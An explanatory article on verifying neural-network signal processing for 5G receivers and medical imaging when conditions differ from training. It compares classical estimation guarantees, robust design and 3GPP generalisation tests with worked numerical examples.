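# Verifying learned signal-processing systems under conditions not seen in training

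## Learned signal processing and what verifying it involves

Signal processing is the branch of engineering that recovers useful quantities from recorded measurements. A mobile base station uses it to turn the voltages at its antennas back into the bits that a phone sent, and a hospital computer uses it to turn a scanner's detector readings into an image. For most of the field's history, engineers derived their methods from a written model of the measurement and the noise. Over the past decade or so, they have replaced parts of those methods, and sometimes nearly all of them, with neural networks fitted to example data. The networks often do better on average. Verifying one means showing how it behaves under conditions that the examples did not contain, but a trained network has no short list of assumptions that an engineer can check against those conditions.

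### From measurements to an estimate

Most problems in the field fit one equation, the measurement model:

y = Ax + n

Here x is the wanted signal, y is the recorded data, n is noise, and the measuring operator A represents everything that happens to the signal before it is recorded. An estimator is any rule that takes y and returns a guess at x.

At a 5G base station, x is a set of symbols, each of which encodes a few bits, and A is the radio channel, which weakens the signal, adds echoes off buildings and shifts its phase between phone and antenna. A is unknown and changes whenever the phone moves, so the phone sends pilots, which are known symbols at agreed places in the transmission. At a pilot p the receiver records y = ap + n, where a is the channel at that point and n is noise. Dividing by p gives a + n/p, the channel plus an error due to noise. Channel estimation means turning these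 scattered, noisy values into an estimate of the channel across the whole transmission. The receiver uses that estimate to undo the channel, works out how likely each bit is to be 0 or 1, and passes the likelihoods to a decoder for the error-correcting code. *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (Elnashar, 2026) simulates a link of this sort, in which a grid of 312 frequencies by 14 time steps, one millisecond long, carries a block of 10,504 data bits. If the decoder cannot recover the block, the phone has to send it again. The usual measure of a receiver is its block error rate, the share of blocks that the decoder fails to recover.

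Scanner makers know the measurement operator A fairly well from the geometry of the machine, but the data are incomplete or noisy. An MRI scan that records only a quarter of the measurements for a 256 by 256 pixel image, to shorten the scan, yields 16,384 equations for 65,536 unknowns. Many images fit those measurements exactly, so the estimator has to use information beyond the measurements to choose one. In CT, lowering the X-ray dose increases the noise n.

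The classical way to pick is to write the grounds down. Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Unfolding*, give the example of sharpening a low-resolution image. They assume that the true image is a combination Ψs of known building blocks, with few of the weights s different from zero, and look for the s that minimises (in the symbols used here)

½‖y − AΨs‖² + ρ‖s‖₁

The first term penalises disagreement with the data. The second is the sum of the absolute weights, which favours images made of few blocks, and ρ sets the balance between them. Anyone can see the assumptions in the formula and ask whether they hold for a given patient or camera.

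How hard these tasks are depends largely on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power. Engineers usually quote it in decibels (dB), ten times its base-ten logarithm, so an SNR of 5 is about 7 dB. In *On the Impact of Site-Specific Training for a Real-World 5G NR System*, Wiesmayr, Baytekin and colleagues (2026) targeted 7 dB in some of the recordings they made with ordinary phones on a 5G testbed at ETH Zurich.

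### Training data and distribution shift

A learned estimator comes about differently. Engineers choose a flexible function F with adjustable numbers θ, its parameters, and collect N pairs of recorded data and correct answers. This is the training data. An optimisation program then looks for the θ that makes the average error over the pairs smallest:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ loss(F_θ(y_t), x_t)

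Shlezinger and colleagues point out that the classical method solves its optimisation problem again for each y, whereas a learned system is typically trained once and then only evaluates the resulting function. The learned system still relies on assumptions, but they are implicit in the choice of training pairs, which makes them much harder to identify.

The pairs also have gaps, because each one needs a known correct answer. No one knows the correct image of a living patient, so developers commonly substitute an image from a slower or higher-dose scan. Wiesmayr and colleagues used the bits of successfully decoded blocks as correct answers, and for failed blocks they waited for a successful retransmission. But a block that never got through has no correct answer, so the data will tend to omit the times when the radio channel was at its worst.

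Distribution shift occurs when the statistics of the data met in use differ from those of the training data. One receiver tested on the ETH recordings contained a small network that the team had trained on synthetic channels from a standard model of city streets. It failed on 46.3% of blocks recorded on a real office floor, and on 24.0% after further training on other recordings from that floor. The team had picked the test recordings so that a strong classical receiver would fail on about one block in ten, so the learned receiver did worse than the classical one even after retraining. The comparison somewhat favors the classical receiver, which started from a better channel estimate.

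### How much of the chain is learned

The term "learned receiver" covers very different designs. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (2023) places classical and learned methods at opposite ends of a spectrum. Distinguishing three points along this spectrum helps with verification.

In the mildest form, one learned block sits inside a classical chain. The receiver from the office-floor test is an example. It estimates the channel from the pilots, makes a first guess at the data symbols, and then estimates the channel again using those guesses as extra pilots. Its only learned part is a network of about 2,500 parameters that merges the two channel estimates, and detection is classical. The equivalent in a scanner is a network that removes noise from an image after classical reconstruction.

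The next degree of learning keeps a classical iterative method and trains parts of it. Many classical methods improve a guess round by round, using settings that an engineer tunes by hand. Deep unfolding, an idea that Shlezinger and colleagues trace to Gregor and LeCun in 2010, fixes the number of rounds and fits the settings to data. The unfolded receiver in the ETH study has only 30 trainable numbers. Other designs put a whole network into every round, so an auditor can't tell from the term "deep unfolding" alone how much of a system's behaviour comes from data.

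The most fully learned receivers replace the processing chain with a network, although a classical decoder usually follows it. DeepRx, the receiver that Elnashar examined, has 1.23 million parameters and maps the received grid directly to bit likelihoods without an explicit channel estimate. Some researchers go further and train the transmitter and receiver together as one network. In *Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications*, Ye, Li and Juang (2026) describe this approach as a change in what the system optimises as well as in how it works.

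How much of a receiver is learned determines what an outsider can inspect. A learned channel estimate is a physical quantity that an engineer can compare with a measured channel, but DeepRx has no such quantity inside it. It also limits how much the system can change with more data. Wiesmayr and colleagues found that extra training on site recordings changed the 30-parameter receiver only marginally and the two receivers built around networks substantially. Still, I would not assume a small learned part is safe, because every later step in the receiver depends on the channel estimate.

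Learned signal processing is also approaching commercial radio networks in the form of a single learned block. In October 2026 the German operator Deutsche Telekom, the equipment maker Nokia and the chip maker NVIDIA reported laboratory measurements of a neural channel estimator running in real time with Nokia's commercial 5G software. In labs in Bonn and Oulu, the estimator typically raised uplink throughput, the rate of data flow from phone to network, by 10 to 15%, and by more in more complex radio channels. TelecomTV's *Nvidia boasts greater AI-RAN and AI factory traction with telcos* (2026) reported that a field trial would follow in 2027. Observer's *Nokia CEO Justin Hotard Takes His Nvidia-Backed Network Pitch to VodafoneThree* (2026), written in the second half of November, still gave field validation as the next step. Nokia and NVIDIA carried a call over T-Mobile's live network in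 the United States in October, but TechRadar's *'This is a wow moment'* pointed out that they released no performance data for the AI with it.

Other groups have tested learned channel estimators over the air and reported larger gains. The Japanese operator SoftBank (2025) reported gains of up to 50% at the edge of a cell, where signals are weakest, and *Sim2Field* (2025) reports more than 40% in an indoor laboratory. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because one is typical and one is a maximum, and each depends on the classical estimator used for comparison. Learned software is already used at scale for a related task, choosing how fast to send data to each phone. The British operator BT announced on 26 November 2026 that such a feature from Ericsson had raised average 5G download speeds across London by 26%, according to TelecomTalk's *How a Software Update Made EE's London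 5G Downloads 26% Faster* (2026). In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared deep-learning CT reconstruction since 2019.

### Conditions missing from the training data

The measurement model helps classify what can go wrong, because the signal, the operator and the noise can each differ from the training data. The equipment settings can also differ, which adds a fourth category.

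A new kind of signal changes x. For a scanner, the new signal could come from a metal implant, or from a child's anatomy when all the training images showed adults. In radio, Elnashar tested DeepRx on QPSK, a simple modulation that carries two bits per symbol and was rare in the network's training data. The network needed an SNR of 2.3 dB to reach a 10% block error rate, while a classical receiver needed 0.4 dB. The network still worked, but the phone would have to transmit with about one and a half times the power for the same error rate.

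The measuring operator A can change. An MRI network trained on one pattern of skipped measurements may be given data with a different pattern after a software update. Radio researchers often simulate this kind of change by holding back some of the standard channel models from training. *NeuromorphicRx* (2025) describes a receiver trained on six of these models and tested on four others. The four test models belong to the same two families as the training models, so the test is milder than moving the receiver to a real building.

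Classical methods can also fail when conditions violate their assumptions. In Elnashar's simulation of a phone moving at roughly 150 km/h (a Doppler shift of 500 Hz), the channel changed so fast between pilots that the classical receiver never reached a 10% block error rate at any SNR up to 18 dB. DeepRx reached it at 12.4 dB. That speed was within DeepRx's training range but broke the classical receiver's assumption that the channel varies smoothly from one pilot to the next. A fair comparison therefore needs to include both conditions outside the network's training range and conditions that violate the classical method's assumptions.

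Changed noise affects n, in amount or in character. The amount is easy to vary. Wiesmayr and colleagues added artificial noise to their recordings in proportion α to the total received power, which lowers an SNR of γ to

γ / (1 + α(γ + 1))

With γ = 5 and α = 0.1, the result is about 3.1, so 7 dB becomes 5 dB. The added noise is white and Gaussian, meaning its values are independent and follow a bell curve. Interference from a neighbouring cell can arrive in bursts, and noise in a low-dose CT image can form streaks, so a system that passes the test with artificial noise could still fail on either.

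The last kind is a configuration that the rules permit but the training never covered, which can occur even when the physical conditions are ordinary. In the set-up that Elnashar simulated, the 5G standard allows one, two or three pilot symbols per millisecond slot, and DeepRx had been trained with one and two. A third pilot gives the receiver more information about the channel, yet DeepRx lost every block from 4 dB upward, while its outputs looked normal (a silent failure). The classical receiver reached a 10% block error rate at 6.4 dB, as it did with two pilots. These results come from a single author's simulations of one public model with one transmitting and two receiving antennas. He puts the precision of the SNR figures at about 0.3 dB, which is far too small a margin to explain the loss of every block. This should be the easiest of the four kinds to guard against, because software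 can refuse a setting that the training didn't cover, provided that somebody has recorded which settings it did.

### Bounds, tests and audits

Evidence about how a system behaves under conditions not seen in training varies in strength. A bound is a mathematical statement that holds for every input in a stated set, including untested ones. A test shows what happened for the inputs tried, and its results apply to other inputs only to the extent that they are similar. An audit is an outside check of the bounds and tests, and of whether they support the claims based on them.

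Elnashar ran DeepRx and the classical receiver side by side, with a simple rule to choose which output to decode. No output value of the combination can therefore be larger than the largest from the two receivers. This bound holds for every possible input, and Elnashar calls the guarantee "degenerate but important". It limits the size of the outputs but does not show whether they are correct. In the test at 500 Hz, one version of the rule chose the failing classical receiver too often, so the combination failed too, even though the bound still held. The first question about a bound is therefore whether the quantity it limits matters.

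The test covered 16 scenarios with 2,200 simulated slots each. It found the failure with three pilots, which the bound does not cover. But each scenario differed from the baseline in only one respect, so the results don't show how the network performs when the phone is moving fast and the signal is also of a rare kind. With four kinds of change and several values of each, the combinations soon become too numerous for any test to cover.

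An auditor would start with the wording of the claim "Typical throughput improvements of 10–15%", which describes laboratory averages and may well be supported by the measurements. To check, an outsider would need to know which radio channels the laboratories reproduced, how the classical estimator was set up, and whether the training and measurement data were separate. Deutsche Telekom's announcement gives none of these details. Even good answers on all three would not show that the estimator is reliable in a city absent from its training data, which is a larger claim that the companies have not made. Ye and colleagues argue that future standards may have to specify a learned model's supported operating regimes, validation conditions and uncertainty indicators, which would give an auditor something definite to check. An auditor would still need specifics like these for a field result. BT's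 26% comes from a working network, but the company published neither the speeds behind the percentage nor a breakdown by neighbourhood, as TelecomTalk noted, so an outsider can neither recompute the average nor tell whether the software made service worse on some streets.

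## What classical methods guarantee, and how mismatch breaks the guarantee

A classical method comes with a theorem stating that if the signal, the measuring operator and the noise meet certain conditions, the estimate has the smallest possible average error, or an error below a stated value. Anyone comparing a network with such a method needs to know both the conditions and the error guarantee. The conditions for three widely used methods are short enough to list, but some are harder to check than others.

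### Linear minimum mean-square error estimation

The linear minimum mean-square error (MMSE) estimator estimates x from the data y by computing Wy, where W is a fixed number or matrix chosen to minimize the average squared error, the mean of ‖x − Wy‖². In *Robust Processing and Learning*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) use this estimator to combine the signals from a base station's antennas into an estimate of the transmitted symbols.

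The theorem guarantees that no other linear rule has a lower average squared error, and the engineer can calculate that error in advance. Both results require knowing the operator A, the means and variances of the signal and the noise, and any correlation between the two. The values need not follow a bell curve, but if they do, no nonlinear rule can do better either. The guarantee applies to the average over many signals and doesn't limit the error in any single one.

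The smallest example has one number for the signal and one for the data, y = x + n, with zero means and no correlation. An estimator that multiplies y by a gain g has the average squared error

error(g) = (1 − g)² · (signal variance) + g² · (noise variance)

The first term is signal that the estimator removes, and the second is noise that it lets through. The best gain is the signal variance divided by the sum of the two variances. An engineer who assumes a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1 sets the gain to 1/1.1, or 0.909, and predicts an error of 0.091.

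Suppose the true noise variance is 1. The estimator still multiplies y by 0.909, so its actual error is 0.835, about nine times the prediction. The best linear estimator for this noise has a gain of 0.5 and an error of 0.5. The engineer can detect the mismatch from the data, because the variance of y is 2.0 instead of the expected 1.1. With 100 independent Gaussian samples, a measured variance typically differs from the true one by about 14%, so a gap this large is hard to miss.

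If the true signal variance is 0.1 and the true noise variance is 1, the variance of y is again 1.1 and the check passes, but the error is 0.827. Always estimating zero would give an error of only 0.1. If x and n are Gaussian, y has exactly the same distribution as under the engineer's assumptions, so no test that uses y alone can tell the two situations apart, however much data we collect.

Explicit assumptions can thus be checked, but not always from the data alone. The engineer in the example needs another kind of measurement, such as a recording of the noise by itself while nobody transmits. Measuring the same x twice with independent noise would also work, because the covariance of the two measurements equals the signal variance, which is either 1 or 0.1. The first method adds the assumption that the noise is the same during a transmission, and the second adds the assumption that the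 noise is independent between measurements.

A network trained on enough Gaussian pairs with the assumed variances would approach the same gain of 0.909, since that is the best possible rule for those pairs, and it would make the same errors when the variances changed. The classical engineer's advantage is that the assumed noise variance of 0.1 is written down, so a colleague can check it against the measured noise.

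### The Kalman filter and the innovation test

The Kalman filter, which Kalman (1960) introduced in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, extends this kind of estimate to a quantity that changes over time, such as the position of a vehicle or the radio channel of a moving phone. The engineer supplies two linear equations. One describes how the quantity, called the state, changes from each time step to the next under random disturbances, and the other describes how each measurement depends on the state and the noise. At every step the filter predicts the state and the measurement, then corrects the predicted state by a fraction of the innovation, which is the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. If the predicted state has an error variance of 1 and the measurement noise has a variance of 0.1, the fraction is again 0.909.

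At every step, the filter is guaranteed to have the lowest average squared error of any linear filter and to report the correct error variance. This requires that both equations are right, that the disturbances and the noise have zero mean and the assumed covariances, that neither is correlated over time or with the other, and that the starting estimate comes with a correct variance. The filter computes its reported variance from the equations without using the measurements, so a filter with a wrong model can report a small error variance indefinitely while its estimates drift away from the truth.

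Textbooks often list Gaussian noise as a condition for the Kalman filter's guarantee. Uhlmann and Julier (2024), in *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, call this one of the most common misconceptions about the filter, since the guarantee needs only correct means and error covariances. The disagreement is mostly about which estimators the filter is compared with. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) explains that with Gaussian noise the filter is as good as any unbiased nonlinear estimator, while with other noise a nonlinear estimator may have a lower error. According to *Goggin's corrected Kalman Filter* (2025), the best filter for non-Gaussian noise can be substantially more complex.

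The difference matters most when the noise has occasional large values. The Kalman correction is proportional to the innovation, without limit, and *Optimally (Distributional-)Robust Kalman Filtering* (2010) identifies this as the filter's weakness against outliers. With a gain of 0.909, a single spurious reading that is off by 100 moves the estimate by about 91. This can happen even when the filter is the best linear one for that noise.

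Engineers can test a running Kalman filter, because the filter predicts the size of its own innovations. In the case with a prediction variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the innovation should have a variance of 1.1. The innovation test divides each squared innovation by its predicted variance. For a measurement of m numbers the equivalent is

νᵀS⁻¹ν

where ν is the innovation and S its predicted covariance matrix. If the model is right, this quantity averages m. With Gaussian noise it also follows a known distribution, the chi-square with m degrees of freedom, which supplies limits for the average. For 100 independent innovations of one number each, the average should fall between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of trials. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) gives the usual reading, after division by m. A value above one means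 that the filter is overconfident or biased, and a value below one means that it is too cautious.

In the one-number example, this test is the same as the variance check. The average is 2.0/1.1, or 1.82, when only the noise variance is wrong, and exactly 1 when both variances are wrong but their sum is correct. With a Kalman filter, we can also check whether successive innovations are correlated. They are uncorrelated in a correct filter, and a wrong split between disturbance and noise usually leaves some correlation. But if the signal takes a new, independent value at every step, a wrong split leaves no correlation, so this check can't detect it either.

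A stronger test compares the filter's actual estimation errors with the covariance it reports. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) calls a filter consistent if its errors average zero and have that covariance. But the test requires the true state, which engineers normally have only in simulation. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) therefore feeds the filter data from a more detailed "truth model" with nonlinearities that the filter's equations omit, and adjusts the assumed covariances until the test statistics match their expected values. The result depends on how realistic the truth model is. Adjusting the covariances to pass the innovation test alone would be riskier, because in the one-number example any two variances that add up to 1.1 would pass.

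The innovation test has exposed physics missing from a filter's model in a real experiment. *Optimal state estimation for cavity optomechanical systems* (2015) describes a Kalman filter that tracks a mechanical vibration using light in an optical cavity. The innovations averaged close to zero, as they should. But when the researchers split them by frequency, two features fell outside the 95% region because the filter's model didn't include them. Most of the deviation was around 200 kHz. Simulated data from a perfectly matched system passed the same tests. The choice of statistic matters because an average over all frequencies could easily have hidden the problem.

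Preprocessing can also make the test misleading. Tracking systems commonly discard measurements that lie too far from the prediction, which is called gating. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the standard chi-square reading isn't valid for the remaining measurements, because the gate has removed the largest innovations. In the one-number example with Gaussian values, suppose the gate discards everything beyond two predicted standard deviations. A filter with a correct model then averages 0.77 and looks too cautious, while the filter that assumes a noise variance of 0.1 when the truth is 1 averages 0.99 and looks almost perfect. An auditor who sees only the accepted measurements would therefore pass the wrong filter. The mismatch is still visible in the rejection rate, which is about 14% when it should be about 5%.

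### Sparse recovery

Linear estimators need the variances of everything. Sparse recovery, also called compressed sensing, needs a different kind of knowledge and covers cases with far fewer measurements than unknowns. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) studied a method that takes all x for which ‖Ax − y‖ is at most ε and picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This method closely resembles the penalised formula for images made of few building blocks, but replaces the weight ρ with a limit ε on the disagreement with the data.

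Their theorem applies to every signal with at most S nonzero entries and every noise vector of length at most ε. The estimate x̂ then satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C · ε

The theorem requires A to satisfy a restricted isometry condition, δ_3S + 3δ_4S < 2. Here δ_S is the smallest number such that A changes the squared length of any vector with at most S nonzero entries by no more than the fraction δ_S. If A roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, two clearly different sparse signals can't produce nearly the same data. The factor C is about 8.8 when δ_4S is 1/5 and about 10.5 when it is 1/4. The guarantee involves no averages or probabilities, so it holds for each individual signal, unlike the linear MMSE and Kalman guarantees.

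Real images are never exactly sparse. A second theorem covers them by adding a term to the error bound, proportional to the sum of the magnitudes of the entries beyond the S largest, divided by the square root of S. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the sparsity assumption becomes less accurate. However, the theorem no longer applies if the noise vector is longer than the ε that the engineer entered.

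Scanner makers can't in practice check the assumption about A, even though they know A and could in principle compute its constants. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (2012) proves that computing the constants is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for all large matrices. Even at S = 1, a direct search for an image of 65,536 pixels would have to examine about 770 quadrillion sets of four columns.

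Mathematicians get round this by proving that randomly chosen measurements satisfy the condition with very high probability. MRI records Fourier coefficients of the image, and for n randomly chosen coefficients of an image with m pixels, Candes and colleagues give the limit

S ≤ C′ · n / (log m)⁶

where C′ is an unspecified constant. With 16,384 measurements and 65,536 pixels, the fraction is about 0.009. C′ would have to exceed 100 before this formula covered an image with a single nonzero entry. Sparse recovery often works far better than that, but the evidence for it at such sizes comes from experiments, much as it does for a network.

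The bound can also be too loose to be useful. An estimator that always outputs zero has an error equal to the signal's norm. With C at 8.8, the bound is below that only if the noise's norm is less than about a ninth of the signal's, which corresponds to an SNR above roughly 19 dB. At 7 dB, the bound is almost four times the signal's norm.

The data y also cannot confirm that the signal is sparse, because the method always returns an image that agrees with y to within ε, whether or not the patient's anatomy fits the assumption. In an underdetermined scan, A also maps some nonzero patterns to zero. Adding one of these patterns to the true image would leave y unchanged, so a check against y could not detect it. Evidence for sparsity has to come from complete scans of similar patients, so it depends on which patients were scanned, just as a training set does.

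### An optimal controller without a margin

In the one-number example, the error grows steadily with the noise variance. Mismatch can have more abrupt effects when an estimate drives a feedback loop. The standard case is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, which controls a machine by applying an optimal control law to the state estimated by a Kalman filter. When the control law uses the exact state, theory guarantees a generous safety margin, so the loop remains stable even if its gain falls by half. Until the late 1970s, nobody had settled whether any such guarantee held with a Kalman filter in the loop.

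Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered the question in an abstract of three words: "There are none." His counterexample is a system with two state variables, one input and one output. Its design has two settings, q for how heavily the controller penalises deviations and σ for the strength of the assumed disturbance. From these he computed a controller gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) and a filter gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Suppose the motor delivers m times the force in the model, where the engineer assumed m = 1. The loop can be stable only if

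m < 1 + 1/(d·f)

With q and σ both at 60, f and d are both 10, and the limit is 1.01. A motor that is 2% too strong therefore makes the machine unstable, although both the filter and the controller are optimal for the assumed model. Larger values of q and σ bring the limit arbitrarily close to 1. Doyle noted that designers had often regarded such increases as making a system less sensitive to errors.

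Optimality under the assumed model gave no protection under a slightly different one. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, to trade some accuracy under the assumed model for robustness.

### Designing for a set of models

Deliberately giving up some accuracy for robustness has since become the subject of a theory. Wang and colleagues call a design robust if its cost function stays below a threshold for every condition in a stated uncertainty set, and if small changes in the conditions cause only proportionately small changes in the function's value. The usual method is minimax design, which finds each candidate's worst condition in the set and picks the candidate that performs best under its worst condition.

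For the one-number estimator, let the set contain all signal variances up to 1 and all noise variances up to 1. The error formula increases with both, so for any gain strictly between 0 and 1, the error is largest when both variances are 1. A gain of 0.5 minimizes this worst-case error and keeps the error at or below 0.5 everywhere in the set. The table compares this gain with the original design.

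| True signal variance | True noise variance | Variance of y | Error with gain 0.909 | Error with gain 0.5 | Lowest linear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.091 | 0.275 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.835 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.827 | 0.275 | 0.091 |

When the engineer's original assumptions are right, the robust gain triples the error. In the bottom row, where the variance check detected nothing, the robust gain cuts the error to a third. The main attraction of a robust design is that it can do this without detecting the mismatch. Even so, always answering zero would have a lower error in that row.

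H-infinity design does not use variances. It treats the signal and the noise as arbitrary and minimises the largest possible ratio of squared error to squared disturbance. In the example it also gives a gain of 0.5, and it guarantees that the squared error is at most half of x² + n² for every x and n, including bursts and deliberate interference. But the bound grows with the disturbance, so it gives no fixed error level unless x and n are also bounded.

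Distributionally robust design assumes a probability distribution but allows for it to be wrong. The engineer chooses a nominal distribution and a radius, and the method minimises the worst average error over all distributions within that radius of the nominal one. For antenna combining, Wang and colleagues describe a set of distributions for which this requires only a small change to the linear MMSE formula. The engineer adds a constant to the variance of the received data before computing the gain, a long-standing technique called diagonal loading. In the example, a constant of 0.9 changes the gain from 1/1.1 to 1/2.0, which is again the minimax value.

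*Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite Horizon* (2024) applies the approach to tracking. The set contains distributions of the entire history of disturbances, so it includes disturbances correlated over time, which the ordinary Kalman guarantee excludes. The paper proves that the resulting filter's error settles to a steady state with bounded covariance.

The distance used to compare distributions has to suit the expected mismatch. If 1% of readings jump to an extreme value, the total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, is at most 0.01 however extreme the value is. The Wasserstein distance also measures how far the probability has moved, so it grows without limit as the value becomes more extreme. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend total variation for outliers and Wasserstein for small errors that affect every sample, such as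 a sensor bias. A design that protects against either type of error may still be vulnerable to the other.

They list three drawbacks of robustness: lower accuracy under nominal conditions, more computation, and the loss of what an adaptive method could have gained by re-estimating the conditions as data arrive. The example illustrates the third drawback, and also a case where adapting would gain nothing. An adaptive estimator that takes the signal variance as 1 and attributes the rest of the variance of y to noise would reach the lowest possible error in the first two rows of the table. In the third row, the variance of y is still the expected 1.1, so the estimator would keep the gain at 0.909 and make the full error of 0.827.

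Robust design still requires the engineer to choose the set, and Wang and colleagues know of no general rule for doing so. If the set is too small, the true conditions may lie outside it, and if it is too large, the design becomes too cautious to be useful. In the example, the Wasserstein distance used in the robust Kalman filter between Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 and of variance 1 is the difference of their standard deviations, about 0.68. If the engineer picked a radius of 0.3, the guarantee would cover Gaussian noise only up to a variance of about 0.38, which excludes the noise that caused the trouble.

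## Stating the operating conditions, the pass mark and the number of tests

Users of a classical method can infer where it should work from its assumptions. A network has no comparable list of assumptions, so its developers have to specify an operating envelope, the set of conditions under which they claim the system works. Before testing that claim, a verifier also has to decide what counts as a pass and how many trials to run.

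### Writing the operating envelope

For a neural receiver, the operating envelope might allow two modulations, one or two pilot symbols per slot, speeds up to 120 km/h, delay spreads (how far apart in time a signal's echoes arrive) from 30 to 300 nanoseconds, and use in city streets and offices. For a CT scanner, it would include scan protocols, a range of X-ray doses and a patient population.

Modulations, pilot patterns and scan protocols come from short lists, so a verifier can test every entry. They are the only part of the operating envelope that testing can cover completely. Each result is still an estimate, because the noise differs from trial to trial.

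Speed, delay spread, SNR and dose vary continuously, so a verifier can only sample them at chosen points. What happens between the points depends on how fast performance can change. Suppose a receiver loses 2% of blocks at both 30 and 60 km/h, and its block error rate can't change by more than L per km/h. Anywhere between those speeds, the rate is then at most

0.02 + 15·L

With L at 0.001, the limit is 3.5%. An engineer who trusts the channel statistics can calculate a linear classical estimator's average error at every speed without L, but has to prove or assume a value of L for a network.

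"City streets" and "adult patients" are harder still to specify, because no set of numbers describes every anatomy, every voice or every arrangement of machines in a factory. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, note that simulations for learned positioning should include clutter parameters. But two factories with the same parameters can have their machines in different places, which changes the echoes that a network uses to locate phones. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, argues that no finite dataset can represent every camera, lighting condition, scene and future use. For this kind of content, the envelope can only name the population that the test cases came from.

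Developers may also not disclose part of the envelope. *5G Positioning Advancements with AI/ML* (2024) describes two categories used in mobile-radio standards. A phone declares its "conditions" to the network as part of its capabilities. This declaration leaves out "additional conditions" that the training assumed, such as speed, Doppler shift or the identity of the cell. An operator who reads only the declaration could therefore switch on a learned feature at a speed it was never trained for.

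### How 3GPP frames generalisation

The mobile-radio standards body, 3GPP, faced these questions when it studied learned components for 5G. *TR 38.843 V1.2.0* (2023), a working draft of the study's report, covers their use in choosing among narrow radio beams, locating phones, and feedback of channel state information (CSI), in which the phone sends the base station a description of the channel between them.

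For CSI feedback, the draft defines its generalisation cases by where the training and test data come from. Gao and colleagues attribute four cases to the same report but number them differently.

| Training data | Test data | Number in the 2023 draft | Number in Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | Scenario A | Case 1 | Case 1 |
| Scenario A | Scenario B | Case 2 | Case 2 |
| Scenario A, then fine-tuning on B | Scenario B | Optional, no number | Case 3 |
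| Mixture of A and B | One scenario from the mixture | Case 3 | Case 4 (test on B) |

Gao and colleagues cite a version from September 2025, so the numbering may have changed between versions. Either way, a company that reports a good "Case 3" result should say whether it means fine-tuning or mixed training, because fine-tuning needs data from the new site and mixed training doesn't need a separate step there.

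Only Case 2 tests unseen conditions, because in every other row the training data include examples from the test scenario. Good results on a mixture show that one network can handle several known environments, but they are not evidence about an environment outside the mixture.

3GPP suggests varying the type of site (city or indoor), the proportion of users indoors, the carrier frequency, the bandwidth, the antenna layout and, for CSI prediction, the speed, with values such as 10, 30, 60 and 120 km/h. However, each company chooses and reports its own scenarios, so it can pick a test scenario B that closely resembles its training scenario A and still report a Case 2 result.

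A network's error can depend heavily on the conditions chosen for training and testing. Gao and colleagues trained five networks to compress channel state information at the phone and reconstruct it at the base station. The most accurate, StarCANet, was trained on data from a simulated conference room. Its squared error was 0.03% of the channel's power in the same room, 13% on simulated streets and 27% in a simulated factory. Fine-tuning on factory data reduced the error there to 0.09%.

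Swapping A and B can also reverse the conclusion. StarCANet trained on the factory had an error of 0.01% on a simulated highway, lower than in the factory, but when trained on the highway it had an error of about 10% in the factory.

Gao and colleagues attribute much of the loss to differences between simulators. One simulator, which traces individual rays, generated the room and the streets, and another, which draws echoes at random, generated the factory and the highway. But the error rose more than 400-fold between the room and the streets, which share a simulator, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing simulators.

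Their fine-tuning used at least 50,000 examples from the new scenario and as many training rounds as the original, which is closer to retraining than to a quick adjustment on site. They also compared the networks only with each other, whereas 3GPP asks for a comparison with the existing non-learned CSI format. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a network with a 27% error is worse than the method it would replace. Their highway results for networks trained on the room and on the streets are identical to a tenth of a decibel for all five designs, which looks like a copying error. The figures quoted here don't rely on those entries.

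### Release 19 and its unfinished tests

Release 19 of the 3GPP standards turned part of the study into binding specifications. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* lists beam management, CSI prediction and positioning as the features that learned components may enhance. In CSI prediction, a neural network in the phone forecasts the channel to compensate for the delay before the base station uses the phone's report. Compression with two neural networks, one in the phone and one in the base station, remained under study, according to Gao and colleagues.

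These specifications mainly cover how phones and base stations identify, switch on, monitor and switch off a learned feature. 3GPP provides neither a standard dataset nor a recommended neural network, so the conformance tests have to establish whether a given phone's neural network works well enough. A separate working group, RAN4, writes the performance requirements.

RAN4's members have disagreed about how much generalisation to test. One proposal at a 3GPP meeting in 2024 was to hold learned features to the existing non-AI requirement in scenarios beyond the main ones. That would be a sensible minimum, since a phone that falls below it would have done better without the neural network. According to a 2025 contribution to 3GPP, networks that generalise better would need fewer test cases. This is reasonable for planning, but somebody has to establish how well a network generalises before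 cutting its tests.

Speed has been a particular difficulty. One company told 3GPP in 2025 that CSI prediction beat reusing the last report, but that generalisation across Doppler shifts needed more work. Mixing Doppler values in the training data improved generalisation but somewhat reduced performance.

The choice of test channels was still open at meeting 118 of 3GPP's group in 2026. In 2025, the phone maker vivo had proposed two standard channel models to 3GPP, with delay spreads of 30 and 300 nanoseconds. At meeting 118, it proposed a generalisation test with the 300-nanosecond model. Huawei and HiSilicon opposed using a more detailed family of models that also describes the directions of the echoes. An earlier contribution to 3GPP had suggested that family as a check on generalisation. These are companies' proposals, and later meetings may have settled the matter.

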